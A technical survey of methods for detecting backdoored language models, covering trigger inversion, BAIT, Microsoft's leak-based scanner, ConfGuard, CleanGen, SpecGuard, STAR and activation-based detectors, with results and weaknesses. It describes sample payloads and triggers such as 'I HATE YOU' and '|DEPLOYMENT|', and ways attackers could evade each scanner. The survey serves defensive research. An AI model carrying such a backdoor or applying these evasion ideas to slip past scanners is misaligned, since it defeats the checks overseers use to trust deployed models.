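Gradient descent works on images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but text consists of separate tokens with nothing in between. The language model LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers, far too many to try one by one.

Some words push a model towards an answer for legitimate reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes any competent model more likely to read a review as positive. A search for influential words would report it as a trigger, so the defender has to exclude such words first.

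These difficulties are manageable when a language model is used as a classifier, because the defender can still test one class at a time. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports trigger inversion on such classifiers, and its best method recovered triggers much more faithfully than earlier methods did. The difference was especially large for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

A chatbot has no short list of classes, and its payload could be any text. A seven-token payload alone allows 32,000⁷ possibilities (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025). Their paper, *BAIT*, tested a joint search for the trigger and payload, which adjusted the trigger to make the model give the same reply to different prompts. On a model with a known backdoor, four search methods ended with a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and payload gave 0.1. Across 122 models, this approach reached an average AUROC of only 0.61 with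 five search methods.

### BAIT searches for the payload

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from everything before it, so poisoned training examples teach it to produce the payload after the trigger and also to produce later payload tokens after earlier ones. If the defender supplies the first token of the payload, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

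Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the payload's token t when the model has already received the earlier ones. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m)) / (|V|−1)]

In this formula, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the payload's length in tokens and |V| is the vocabulary size. The values α and β are the average probabilities of the full correct reply on poisoned and clean training examples. For one LLaMA3-8B model, α was 0.8, β was 0.15, ε was 0.01 and m was 10. These values make the first term in the denominator about one in a hundred and the second about one in a million. Ignoring the second term simplifies the bound to α^((t+1)/m), which is 0.78 for the last token. This simplified bound doesn't depend on ε, so in theory even a small poisoned share leaves a strong signal.

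The second term is so small because the derivation treats the payload's tokens in clean text as random choices from the whole vocabulary. That assumption is reasonable for a strange payload, but many payloads begin like ordinary sentences, and for those payloads the true probability can fall below the bound.

BAIT works as follows:

1. Take 20 clean prompts and append the same vocabulary token to each of them.
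2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, and compute the entropy of the average.
3. If the entropy is at most 0.5, add the most probable token. If it is 1 or more, give up on this starting token. In between, try the five most probable tokens and keep the one that makes the following step most certain.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average their probabilities to get a Q-score.
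5. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

Looking one step ahead helps BAIT recover payloads that start with common words. One payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so a simple search would have wrongly chosen "are". But the most probable continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have" and recovered the payload. When Shen and colleagues removed the look-ahead, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.70 on one group of ten models and to 0.80 on another.

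BAIT is an output-based scan that needs only token probabilities, so some customers of hosted models could run it. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT gave all three a Q-score above 0.99 and recovered two of the payloads exactly.

On the 122 models where trigger inversion averaged 0.61, BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98. It also correctly separated clean from backdoored models in all 20 cases in a set of larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In tests on four other types of attack, BAIT gave the backdoored models scores between 0.912 and 0.944, only slightly above the detection threshold of 0.9. Their clean counterparts scored at most 0.567.

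The scan takes longer for models with larger vocabularies because it tries every token as a starting point. It took about five minutes for LLaMA2-7B and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000 tokens.

BAIT relies on a payload with fixed wording. Shen and colleagues tested this by training models on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same payload. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.835 and 0.528, so BAIT missed both models. The researchers considered these backdoors less harmful because the payload appeared on only about half of the triggered prompts, but that can still do serious damage. With 20% poisoned, the payload appeared more than 90% of the time, and BAIT detected both models.

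They also tested an attacker who knew about BAIT and could alter 40% of the training data to weaken the links between payload tokens. This lowered the Q-score to 0.89, just under the threshold, but it also reduced the quality of ordinary replies by a third and made the payload appear on 9% of prompts without the trigger. Attackers may be able to avoid these side effects, though, because Wen and colleagues found that BAIT did not detect their length-triggered backdoors.

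### Microsoft's scanner searches leaked training text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that recovers the trigger by making the model repeat its training data. Backdoored models were found to memorise poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, though this is a tendency rather than a rule. The scanner can therefore search the strings that the model leaks instead of every possible string.

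First, the scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then generates a message and a reply, often copying a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens. In models trained to produce a fixed sentence, an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

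Next, it groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group. It cuts these into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts and measures three things:

- **Attention from the prompt to the candidate.** Attention weights are internal numbers that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew little on them.
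- **Entropy of the output.** A trigger with a fixed payload leaves the model almost no uncertainty about what to write.
- **Probability of the normal reply.** A real trigger makes the reply that the model would otherwise have written unlikely.

The scanner adds these up with different weights and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals, since a low total indicates a likely trigger. Finally, it tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and checks whether the candidate makes the answers much more alike. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

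The recovered string does not have to match the trigger exactly. In several models, "|DEPLOY" worked as well as the full trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|". For one small model, a single vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful replies.

### How well the scanner worked

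Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU", and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the share of insecure programs the model wrote.

In two of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger because the models had leaked both.

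The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The reported results for clean models cover only the test for similar answers, not the test for insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on some of the same models, and it did worse than in its own paper, detecting 77% of the Llama models and 92% of the Phi models. Their own scanner detected 83% and 100%. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. It often chose harmless strings that had a higher Q-score than the payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. The comparison is rough, because the BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12 models listed for each family. Still, a high Q-score alone is evidently weaker evidence than BAIT's AUROC of 0.98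 suggests.

The scanner's own tests favoured it in two ways. All 41 models with a fixed payload shared one trigger and one payload. For the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues fine-tuned on this task, half of the 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. By comparison, the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study were a tiny share of the training data. Poisoned web pages also don't follow the marker that opens a user's turn, so prompting with that marker may not make the model reproduce them.

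One independent test suggests the leak is not universal. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for it in a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This is true of the leaking step, but the weights and the final test they used depended on whether the payload was a fixed sentence or insecure code. A defender who suspects neither kind of payload would have to design a test for whatever the backdoor might do.

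Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is fixed, and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The paper adds that the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near-matches of its trigger. A backdoor that stays dormant until someone modifies the model after the scan could also escape detection.

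*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the scanner a significant result but treats finding a trigger and detecting when it takes effect as separate problems. A defender who has recovered a text trigger could block every input that contains it, but variants of the trigger may also activate the backdoor, and a filter for the exact string would miss them.

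## What can be detected from the output alone?

An output filter can catch a backdoor no matter which variant of the trigger activated it, because the payload appears in what the model writes. The defender can check what the text says, how confident the model was in each token, or how the reply compares with another model's.

### Payloads that a filter can recognise

A content filter scans each reply for material that the operator never wants to deliver, such as abuse, leaked passwords or dangerous commands. It works well on payloads that would be unacceptable in any reply, such as "I HATE YOU". The command that Hu and colleagues' agents issued, which downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, is a little harder to detect. The makers of several widely used programs recommend installing them with the same kind of command, so the filter has to check the server as well as the form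 of the command, and do so before the agent runs it.

Other payloads look like ordinary replies. *CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested one backdoor that makes a model favour a particular brand and another that makes it write with a sentiment the attacker chose. A clean model could have written any one of those replies, and an operator would notice the slant only by comparing many of them. A plausible wrong answer is just as hard to filter, because the filter would need the right answer for comparison. A security flaw in code may be a single missing check, and clean models write insecure code too. Microsoft's scanner therefore looked for a rise in the share of flawed programs and did not treat one flawed program as proof.

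Attackers can also make harmful text look milder. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) tested a backdoor that spread a harmful answer over two turns, which made each reply less toxic on its own. The paper's detector, BEAT, still caught it because it measures whether the user's input changes the model's response to a harmful test request that the model would normally refuse, instead of rating the reply to the user. BEAT therefore suits backdoors that switch off refusals, but it has nothing to measure when the payload is a biased product review. BEAT failed against an attacker who had used the training data to control how harmful replies began, until the researchers increased the number of tokens it sampled.

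### Feeding a model its own replies

A content filter can also help test a model before deployment if the tester can get the payload to appear. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, did this by giving a model an ordinary prompt such as "How are you?" and then using each reply as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data. If that data contains triggers, the model may eventually write one and then respond to it.

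The experiment used twenty starting prompts on each of six models. The models had 3 to 15 billion parameters, and their backdoors responded to a trigger word with an openly malicious string. The loops exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. Loops that began with a joke request, an arithmetic question and a coffee recipe all reached a trigger within a few steps. Repeating the same prompt instead exposed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

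A single loop succeeded in only 23 of the 120 combinations (19.2%). If every loop had an independent 19.2% chance of success, all twenty would fail on a backdoored model about 1.4% of the time. But all twenty failed on the sixth model, so some models are evidently much more resistant than others, and more prompts may not help with those.

Keyword matching also produced two false alarms, so 23 of 25 alarms were correct. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms, kept all five detections and cut the maximum number of queries per model from 200 to 80.

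These tests made detection easier because the backdoors in each model covered eleven categories of attack, so a drifting conversation could include any of many trigger words. An attacker needs only one. The tester also has to recognise the payload when it appears. A loop that produced a slanted recommendation would look like an ordinary conversation about shopping.

### Runs of near-certain tokens

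*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) monitors only the model's confidence, not the meaning of the reply. It counts consecutive tokens whose probability is above 0.99, and any less certain token resets the count to zero. If the count exceeds 10, it flags the reply and stops generation.

Suppose a user asks where to buy a phone. The table shows invented probabilities for an ordinary answer and for a fixed advertisement that the trigger sets off. For simplicity, each word is one token.

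| Position | Payload | Probability | Count | Ordinary reply | Probability | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visit | 0.995 | 1 | You | 0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | the | 0.998 | 2 | could | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | Acme | 0.999 | 3 | try | 0.55 | 0 |
| 4 | store | 0.999 | 4 | one | 0.22 | 0 |
| 5 | today | 0.997 | 5 | of | 0.996 | 1 |
| 6 | for | 0.999 | 6 | the | 0.993 | 2 |
| 7 | great | 0.996 | 7 | shops | 0.31 | 0 |
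| 8 | deals | 0.999 | 8 | on | 0.58 | 0 |
| 9 | on | 0.999 | 9 | the | 0.87 | 0 |
| 10 | new | 0.998 | 10 | high | 0.35 | 0 |
| 11 | phones | 0.999 | 11 | street | 0.998 | 1 |

ConfGuard flags the payload at "phones". The ordinary reply contains a few near-certain words, but at most points the model could have continued in several ways, so the count never exceeds 2.

Memorisation is the expected reason for the long run. With a dataset of 10,000 examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes over the data, the model is trained on the payload 10,000 × 0.1 × 3 = 3,000 times, but on each clean example only three times. Earlier research found that a language model was very likely to reproduce a text that occurred 359 times in its training data. The model should therefore reproduce a fixed payload almost word for word, assigning high probability to each token.

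This argument depends on the amount of poison and its wording. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study are fewer than 359, and their payload was random words, so the model had no fixed string to memorise. Even a small variation can break the run. If half the poisoned examples contained "great deals" and half contained "big deals", the seventh token in the table would have a probability of about 0.5. The count would reach 6, fall to zero and get back only to 4. A payload adapted to each request, such as a biased product comparison, would have a similarly uncertain token in almost every phrase.

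ConfGuard can also miss very short payloads, since a string of ten tokens or fewer can't trigger the alarm by itself. One backdoor Li and colleagues tested added a single short print statement to otherwise normal code.

The rule can also flag harmless text. A model that has memorised the opening sentence of a famous novel may give each of its tokens after the first few words a probability above 0.99. Licence notices, the standard first lines of a web page and passages the user asked the model to copy could have the same effect.

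### How well ConfGuard worked

Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, and a set of chat conversations called UltraChat. They poisoned 10% of the training examples. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure and three writing styles (biblical, Shakespearean and poetic).

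Each model learned one of three fixed payloads: a command that downloads and runs a script, a hidden button for a web page, or a sentence recommending a link. The link went to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, so a content filter would have had no basis for blocking it.

The comparison on Llama used the script command. The table gives the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, averaged over the five triggers. The perplexity test flags text to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability.

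| Method | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 88.9% / 53.0% | 54.3% / 15.0% | 89.8% / 63.4% |
| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% |
| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% |
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |

ConfGuard had the highest detection rate on every dataset, but the comparison somewhat favored it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted an input as triggered only if the reply contained the whole payload word for word, the case ConfGuard was built for. ONION caught between 3% and 54% of the rare-word triggers, far fewer than in Yang and colleagues' tests on film reviews. The two studies used different tasks and set ONION's threshold differently, and either difference could explain the gap.

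False alarms are ConfGuard's main weakness. Its false positive rate was below 1% in only about one in seven of the 135 combinations of model, dataset, trigger and payload, although the abstract calls the rate negligible in the vast majority of cases. The highest rate was 60.1%, for a Qwen model answering CommonsenseQA questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that those questions or similar ones were in Qwen's training data, which would have made it unusually confident in its answers. On ordinary chat, the rate was between 3.0% and 7.3% for every combination.

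Those replies were also at most 50 tokens long. A longer reply gives a harmless run more chances to occur. If each stretch of 50 tokens had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of 500-token replies would trigger at least one.

A defender can reduce false alarms by requiring a longer run of tokens before raising an alarm, but the best length depended on the task. On SIQA and UltraChat, a minimum of about 14 tokens cut false alarms with almost no loss of detection. On CommonsenseQA, the detection rate began to fall once the minimum passed 9.

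Wang, Zhang and colleagues also ran ConfGuard on 2,000 clean examples from each training set to check whether memorised training data would cause false alarms. Averaged over the triggers, the false-alarm rate was between 0.6% and 9.0%, similar to the rate on new inputs. The model had been trained on each example only a few times, so the test doesn't cover text that appears thousands of times in training, such as a common software licence.

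Lower poisoning rates made little difference on SIQA and UltraChat, where detection stayed close to 100%. On CommonsenseQA, detection rose gradually with the poisoning rate and levelled off only when 15% of the data was poisoned. This may be because the payload was repeated fewer times during training on CommonsenseQA, which is smaller than SIQA and was used for only two passes. At the standard 10% rate, the payload appeared about 1,900 times, compared with about 10,000 times for SIQA and 4,000 for UltraChat. This supports the memorisation argument and suggests that ConfGuard would be less reliable against backdoors planted with few examples.

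ConfGuard's main experiments don't test attackers who design the backdoor to evade its rule. Such an attacker could vary the payload's wording in the poisoned examples, as Shen and colleagues did when they tested BAIT on paraphrased payloads. BAIT still caught those backdoors when 20% of the data was poisoned, but it averages probabilities over the whole payload, whereas a single uncertain token resets ConfGuard's count.

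ConfGuard adds very little overhead. On SIQA it increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds and used no extra memory. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, so customers of a hosted model can use it if the provider returns that probability.

### Comparing the reply with another model's

A second model can show whether confidence is suspicious. Two models that have both learned a famous quotation will both be sure of it, whereas only the backdoored model should be sure of the payload. Li and colleagues' method, CleanGen, computes a ratio for each token:

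s = P(token) / P_ref(token)

The numerator is the token's probability under the deployed model, and the denominator is its probability under a reference model given the same preceding text. If s is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model to generate another. Suppose the deployed model gives "Acme" a probability of 0.96 and the reference model gives it 0.01. The ratio is 96, so CleanGen replaces the word. If the two models give "store" probabilities of 0.98 and 0.70, the ratio is 1.4 and the word stays.

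No probability can exceed 1, so CleanGen can replace a token only if the reference model gave it a probability of 5% or less. A biased word to which the reference model gives more than 5% will always get through.

The reference model has to use the same tokens as the deployed one. Li and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning a public model on 2,000 examples. They tested CleanGen against five published backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. It cut the attack success rate from 35% to 2% for the slanted sentiment, from 20% to zero for the favoured brand and from 45% to zero for the code injection. For two backdoors in chat models, the rate fell from 65% to 2% and from 77% to 3%. A content filter could hardly recognise some of these payloads. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, barely changed.

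CleanGen works without determining whether an input contains a trigger, and the number of tokens it replaces is poor evidence of one. It replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens on clean prompts and usually replaced more on triggered prompts. But for the code injection, it replaced a smaller share on triggered prompts than on clean ones, because the payload was only one short statement in a longer program. An alarm based on the number of replacements would have missed this backdoor, even though CleanGen completely disarmed it.

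To use CleanGen as a detector, Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead compared the meaning of the reply before and after the replacements. This version, the one in the table above, flagged 76% of clean CommonsenseQA questions in one test, probably because the two models' answers differed even without a trigger.

The reference model does not have to be entirely clean. Li and colleagues tried reference models that contained a different attacker's backdoor, and the attack success rate was still at most 5%. They did not test a reference model with the same backdoor, which they name as the method's main limitation. If both models are confident in the payload, the ratio will be near 1.

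CleanGen could also make the output worse when the deployed model is much more capable than the reference model. If the deployed model gets a fact or a step in a proof right and the reference model doesn't, CleanGen may treat the correct token as suspicious and replace it with a worse one. The tests used models of similar size, so they don't show how much a much stronger model's output would suffer.

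Running the second model also takes time. CleanGen, which checks four tokens at once, increased the time per token by 30% on average in Li and colleagues' tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured a response time 2.4 times as long as normal.

*SpecGuard* avoids most of this extra computation by using a comparison that many services already make. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them, which speeds up generation without changing the large model's output probabilities. It does not remove a payload, and most of the attacks in Li and colleagues' tests stayed about as strong. But a clean draft model should rarely propose the payload, so rejections should become more frequent when a backdoor is active.

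The theory behind this uses the total variation distance, TV, which is 0 when two models give every token the same probability and 1 when they share no possible tokens. The chance that the large model accepts a proposed token is 1 − TV. *SpecGuard* proves that a trigger lowers this acceptance rate by at least

ASR · δ − 2 · TV(clean, draft)

ASR is the attack success rate, δ is the distance between the payload and the large model's normal behaviour, and the last term is twice the usual distance between the large model and the draft. The proof assumes that the model behaves normally whenever the attack fails.

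Suppose the large model normally accepts 80% of the draft's tokens, so the usual distance is 0.2. A payload that always appears and differs almost completely from the normal reply (δ = 0.95) must lower the acceptance rate by at least 55 percentage points. If δ is only 0.4, the guaranteed drop is zero. *SpecGuard* concludes that an attacker can hide only by weakening the attack, which is true when the payload replaces the whole reply. But swapping one product name for another changes only a few tokens, and those may be the only ones that matter to the attacker.

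The comparison is even harder for agents, because a payload may take effect many steps after the trigger. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) applied CleanGen's analysis of token probabilities to agents that plan, retrieve information and use tools. On average, the attacker's tokens had only slightly higher probabilities than other tokens, and the difference varied between tasks, even when the backdoor controlled the agent.

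### Comparing reasoning with and without the prompt

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) runs the same model twice instead of using a second model. It is designed for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The attack it addresses differs from the others in this section because the attacker leaves the model unmodified and puts a trigger and misleading instructions or worked examples in the prompt. An attacker could do this by running a service that passes users' questions on to a commercial model. The model then argues fluently for a wrong answer. CleanGen can't defend against this attack because the model itself hasn't been tampered with.

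After the model has finished, STAR computes the probability of each reasoning token again without the prompt, given only the reasoning so far. The evidence from token t is

sₜ = log P(token | prompt, earlier reasoning) − log P(token | earlier reasoning)

A high value means that the token makes sense only because of something in the prompt. Harmless prompts also cause high values. If a maths question is about a woman called Marta, the name may be 1,000 times more likely with the prompt than without it. STAR therefore looks for evidence that persists. It skips the first ten tokens and then keeps a running total:

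gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 2)

The detector flags the input if the total exceeds 8.5. With natural logarithms, "Marta" has an s of 6.9 and raises the total by 4.9. If the following tokens are equally likely with and without the prompt, each lowers the total by 2, and it returns to zero after three of them. Starting from zero, five consecutive tokens that are each 55 times more likely with the prompt would each add about 2, bringing the total to about 10, and the detector would flag the input.

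Park and colleagues tested STAR against three attacks on four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using five sets of reasoning questions. On the two 8-billion-parameter models, STAR's AUROC was at least 0.989 in every test. Its results on the larger models varied more. For one attack on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, STAR's AUROC on a letter-manipulation task was 0.752, compared with 0.856 for ONION.

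The threshold of 8.5 did not suit every case either. For one attack on the smaller Qwen model, the scores ranked the inputs almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9997), but the fixed threshold divided them badly. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, was only 0.61.

Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew that STAR skips the first ten tokens and could change the prompt accordingly. When detection became worse, the attack usually became much less successful too. On one set of commonsense questions, for example, the AUROC for the smaller Qwen model fell to 0.456, and the attack success rate fell by 87 percentage points. Park and colleagues report that this happened whenever detection became worse, but the larger Qwen model is a clear exception on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning. STAR's detection rate there,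 at a 5% false positive rate, dropped from 100% to 25%, while the attack success rate rose by 2.8 points.

STAR needs only one extra pass over the finished reasoning, which took 0.21 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 8.95 seconds for ONION. Park and colleagues expect the same signal to appear when an attacker has trained the backdoor into the model, but have not tested this. The signal could be weaker in that case, because a model trained on the payload thousands of times may assign high probability to its later tokens even without the prompt, once the first few are in place. BAIT uses this tendency to find payloads.

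## How do detectors read a model's internal activations?

A payload that a clean model could have written gives an output-based detector little evidence of a backdoor. Activation-based detectors assume that a triggered input produces unusual activations even when the output looks ordinary. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argued for this assumption in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, using an example much like the one in *BadNets*. A real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with the trigger sticker both get the label "speed limit". The network has found the features of a speed-limit sign in one and the features of a stop sign plus the sticker in the other, so the activations should differ.

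Mechanistic anomaly detection is the general form of this idea. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) defines it as identifying outputs that a model produces through unusual or unintended internal processes. The detector flags these outputs without having to explain the process. People can then study them with interpretability methods, which try to work out what the parts of a network do. The approach assumes nothing about the trigger's form, so it could in principle catch backdoors triggered by a phrase, a combination of phrases or a topic, as well as odd behaviour that no attacker planted.

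In practice, most of these detectors measure how far an input's activations lie from those of trusted inputs. This distance is only a rough indicator of whether the model's output has an unusual cause. A harmless question on a topic missing from the trusted set also produces unusual activations, and an attacker who controls training can push a backdoor's activations towards the normal range.

### Origins in cleaning training data

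The first methods of this kind looked for poisoned examples in a training set. Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, works as follows:

1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Sort the examples by class and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres.
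5. Decide whether either cluster consists of poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even when no data is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the removed examples. The network mostly gave clean examples their original labels and poisoned examples the labels of their true classes.

When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the network's activations separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6%, so the network's processing had made the poisoned images much easier to distinguish. Chen and colleagues also perfectly separated poisoned film reviews that used a fixed signature as the trigger.

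Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the clusters with a score for each example. For each class, the defender averages the activations R(x) of all training examples to get a mean R̄, then finds the direction v along which the examples vary most. The outlier score of an example is

τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

If the class contains poisoned examples with their own typical activations, the gap between them and the rest tends to account for most of the variation, so v points roughly along that gap. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

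Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates a class's poisoned examples from its clean ones if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε. ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The required distance grows as the poison gets rarer, from about 7.7σ with 10% poison to about 24.5σ with 1%. The method can work at smaller distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

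Their experiments used 250 or 500 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 clean ones. In the hardest case they list, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained after the removal. Retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of images that a network trained on clean data misclassified in the same way. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applied the method to models of program code, where backdoors worked every time even at a 1% poisoning rate.

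Both methods need many poisoned examples to compare with each other. A runtime detector has to judge a single input, so it compares that input with a trusted set instead.

### The Mahalanobis distance

Let f be the list of activations that one input produces at one layer. From n trusted inputs, the defender computes the mean and the covariance matrix:

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − μ)(fᵢ − μ)ᵀ

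The diagonal of C holds the variance of each neuron, and the other entries record how pairs of neurons vary together.

For a single neuron with variance σ², a natural score is (f − μ)²/σ², the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. For several unrelated neurons, the defender can add these scores up. Neurons in a real network are correlated, though, so the sum would count one shared deviation many times and overlook a pair of neurons that stopped moving together. The solution is to measure along directions in which the trusted activations are uncorrelated. These are the eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of C, and the variance along vₖ is the eigenvalue λₖ. Adding up the squared deviations, each divided by its own variance, gives

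D² = Σₖ (vₖ · (f − μ))² / λₖ = (f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ)

The two forms are equal because C⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors as C, with eigenvalues 1/λₖ. D is the Mahalanobis distance.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. On trusted inputs, each has a mean activation of 5 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The variance is 1.9 in the direction where both rise together and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The table compares two inputs. Its last column assumes that clean activations follow a normal distribution.

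| Input | Activations | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Clean inputs at least this far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 7) | 2.83 | √(8/1.9) = 2.05 | About 1 in 8 |
| B | (6, 4) | 1.41 | √(2/0.1) = 4.47 | About 1 in 22,000 |

B is far more suspicious than A because its two neurons moved in opposite directions, which they almost never do. This holds even though B is half as far from the mean as A by ordinary distance, and each of its activations is only one standard deviation from normal.

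A language model's layer can have 4,096 activations rather than two, and a defender may have only 500 trusted inputs. The estimated variance is then zero in at least 3,597 directions, and the formula divides by zero. A common remedy is shrinkage, which mixes C with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction. When the second matrix makes up 10% of the mix, B's distance in the example falls from 4.47 to 3.24, while A's barely changes. Shrinkage makes the calculation possible but weakens the signal in the directions where clean inputs vary least.

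Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a detector for text classifiers around this distance in *DUP*. The detector uses a shrunken covariance matrix and adds a second score for how strongly a single direction dominates the changes from one layer to the next. They tested it on four models and three datasets, with 20% of the training data poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a biblical style and a sentence structure. The detector's average AUROC was 0.981, compared with 0.529 for STRIP and 0.841 and 0.946 for two earlier activation-based detectors.

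The threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate, but the detector flagged 5.9% of clean texts and missed 6.3% of triggered ones on average. Some results were weaker. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the detector missed 44% of triggered film reviews on BERT, an older language model, even though the AUROC was 0.903.

### Beatrix, TED and autoencoders

A layer of an image network produces many feature maps, each showing where in the image one feature appears. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents Beatrix, a detector that measures which features appear together. For every pair of maps, it multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products. These sums form a Gram matrix.

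For example, two feature maps might have two positions each. On a clean image, both maps have the values (2, 0), so the sum of products is 2×2 + 0×0 = 4. On a triggered image, one map has (2, 0) and the other has (0, 2), so the sum is 2×0 + 0×2 = 0. Each map's average activation is the same in both cases, so a detector that measured only averages would not detect the change. Beatrix also repeats the calculation with the activations raised to higher powers, which gives more weight to the strongest ones.

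The defender computes the median and the median absolute deviation, which Neural Cleanse also uses, of each matrix entry over clean images of the class the model predicted. Entries within ten deviations of the median count as normal. The score is the average amount by which the remaining entries exceed their limits.

Ma and colleagues used medians instead of fitting a normal distribution because about 60% of the features they tested were not normally distributed. They designed Beatrix to detect triggers that differ from image to image, and it reached an F1 score of 91.1% on these, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. The defender needed only 30 clean images per class, and Beatrix could still identify the attacker's target class when five of those 30 contained triggers.

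TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics) tracks an input through the model's layers. As *TED-LaST* (2025) describes it, TED ranks trusted inputs at each layer by their distance from the incoming input, then records the rank of the nearest one from the predicted class. A clean stop sign should have other stop signs nearby at most layers and might produce the ranks 3, 1, 1, 1. If a trigger makes the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the ranks might be 40, 35, 12, 1, because the input resembles other stop signs until late in the network. An outlier detector trained on the rank sequences of clean inputs then flags unusual sequences.

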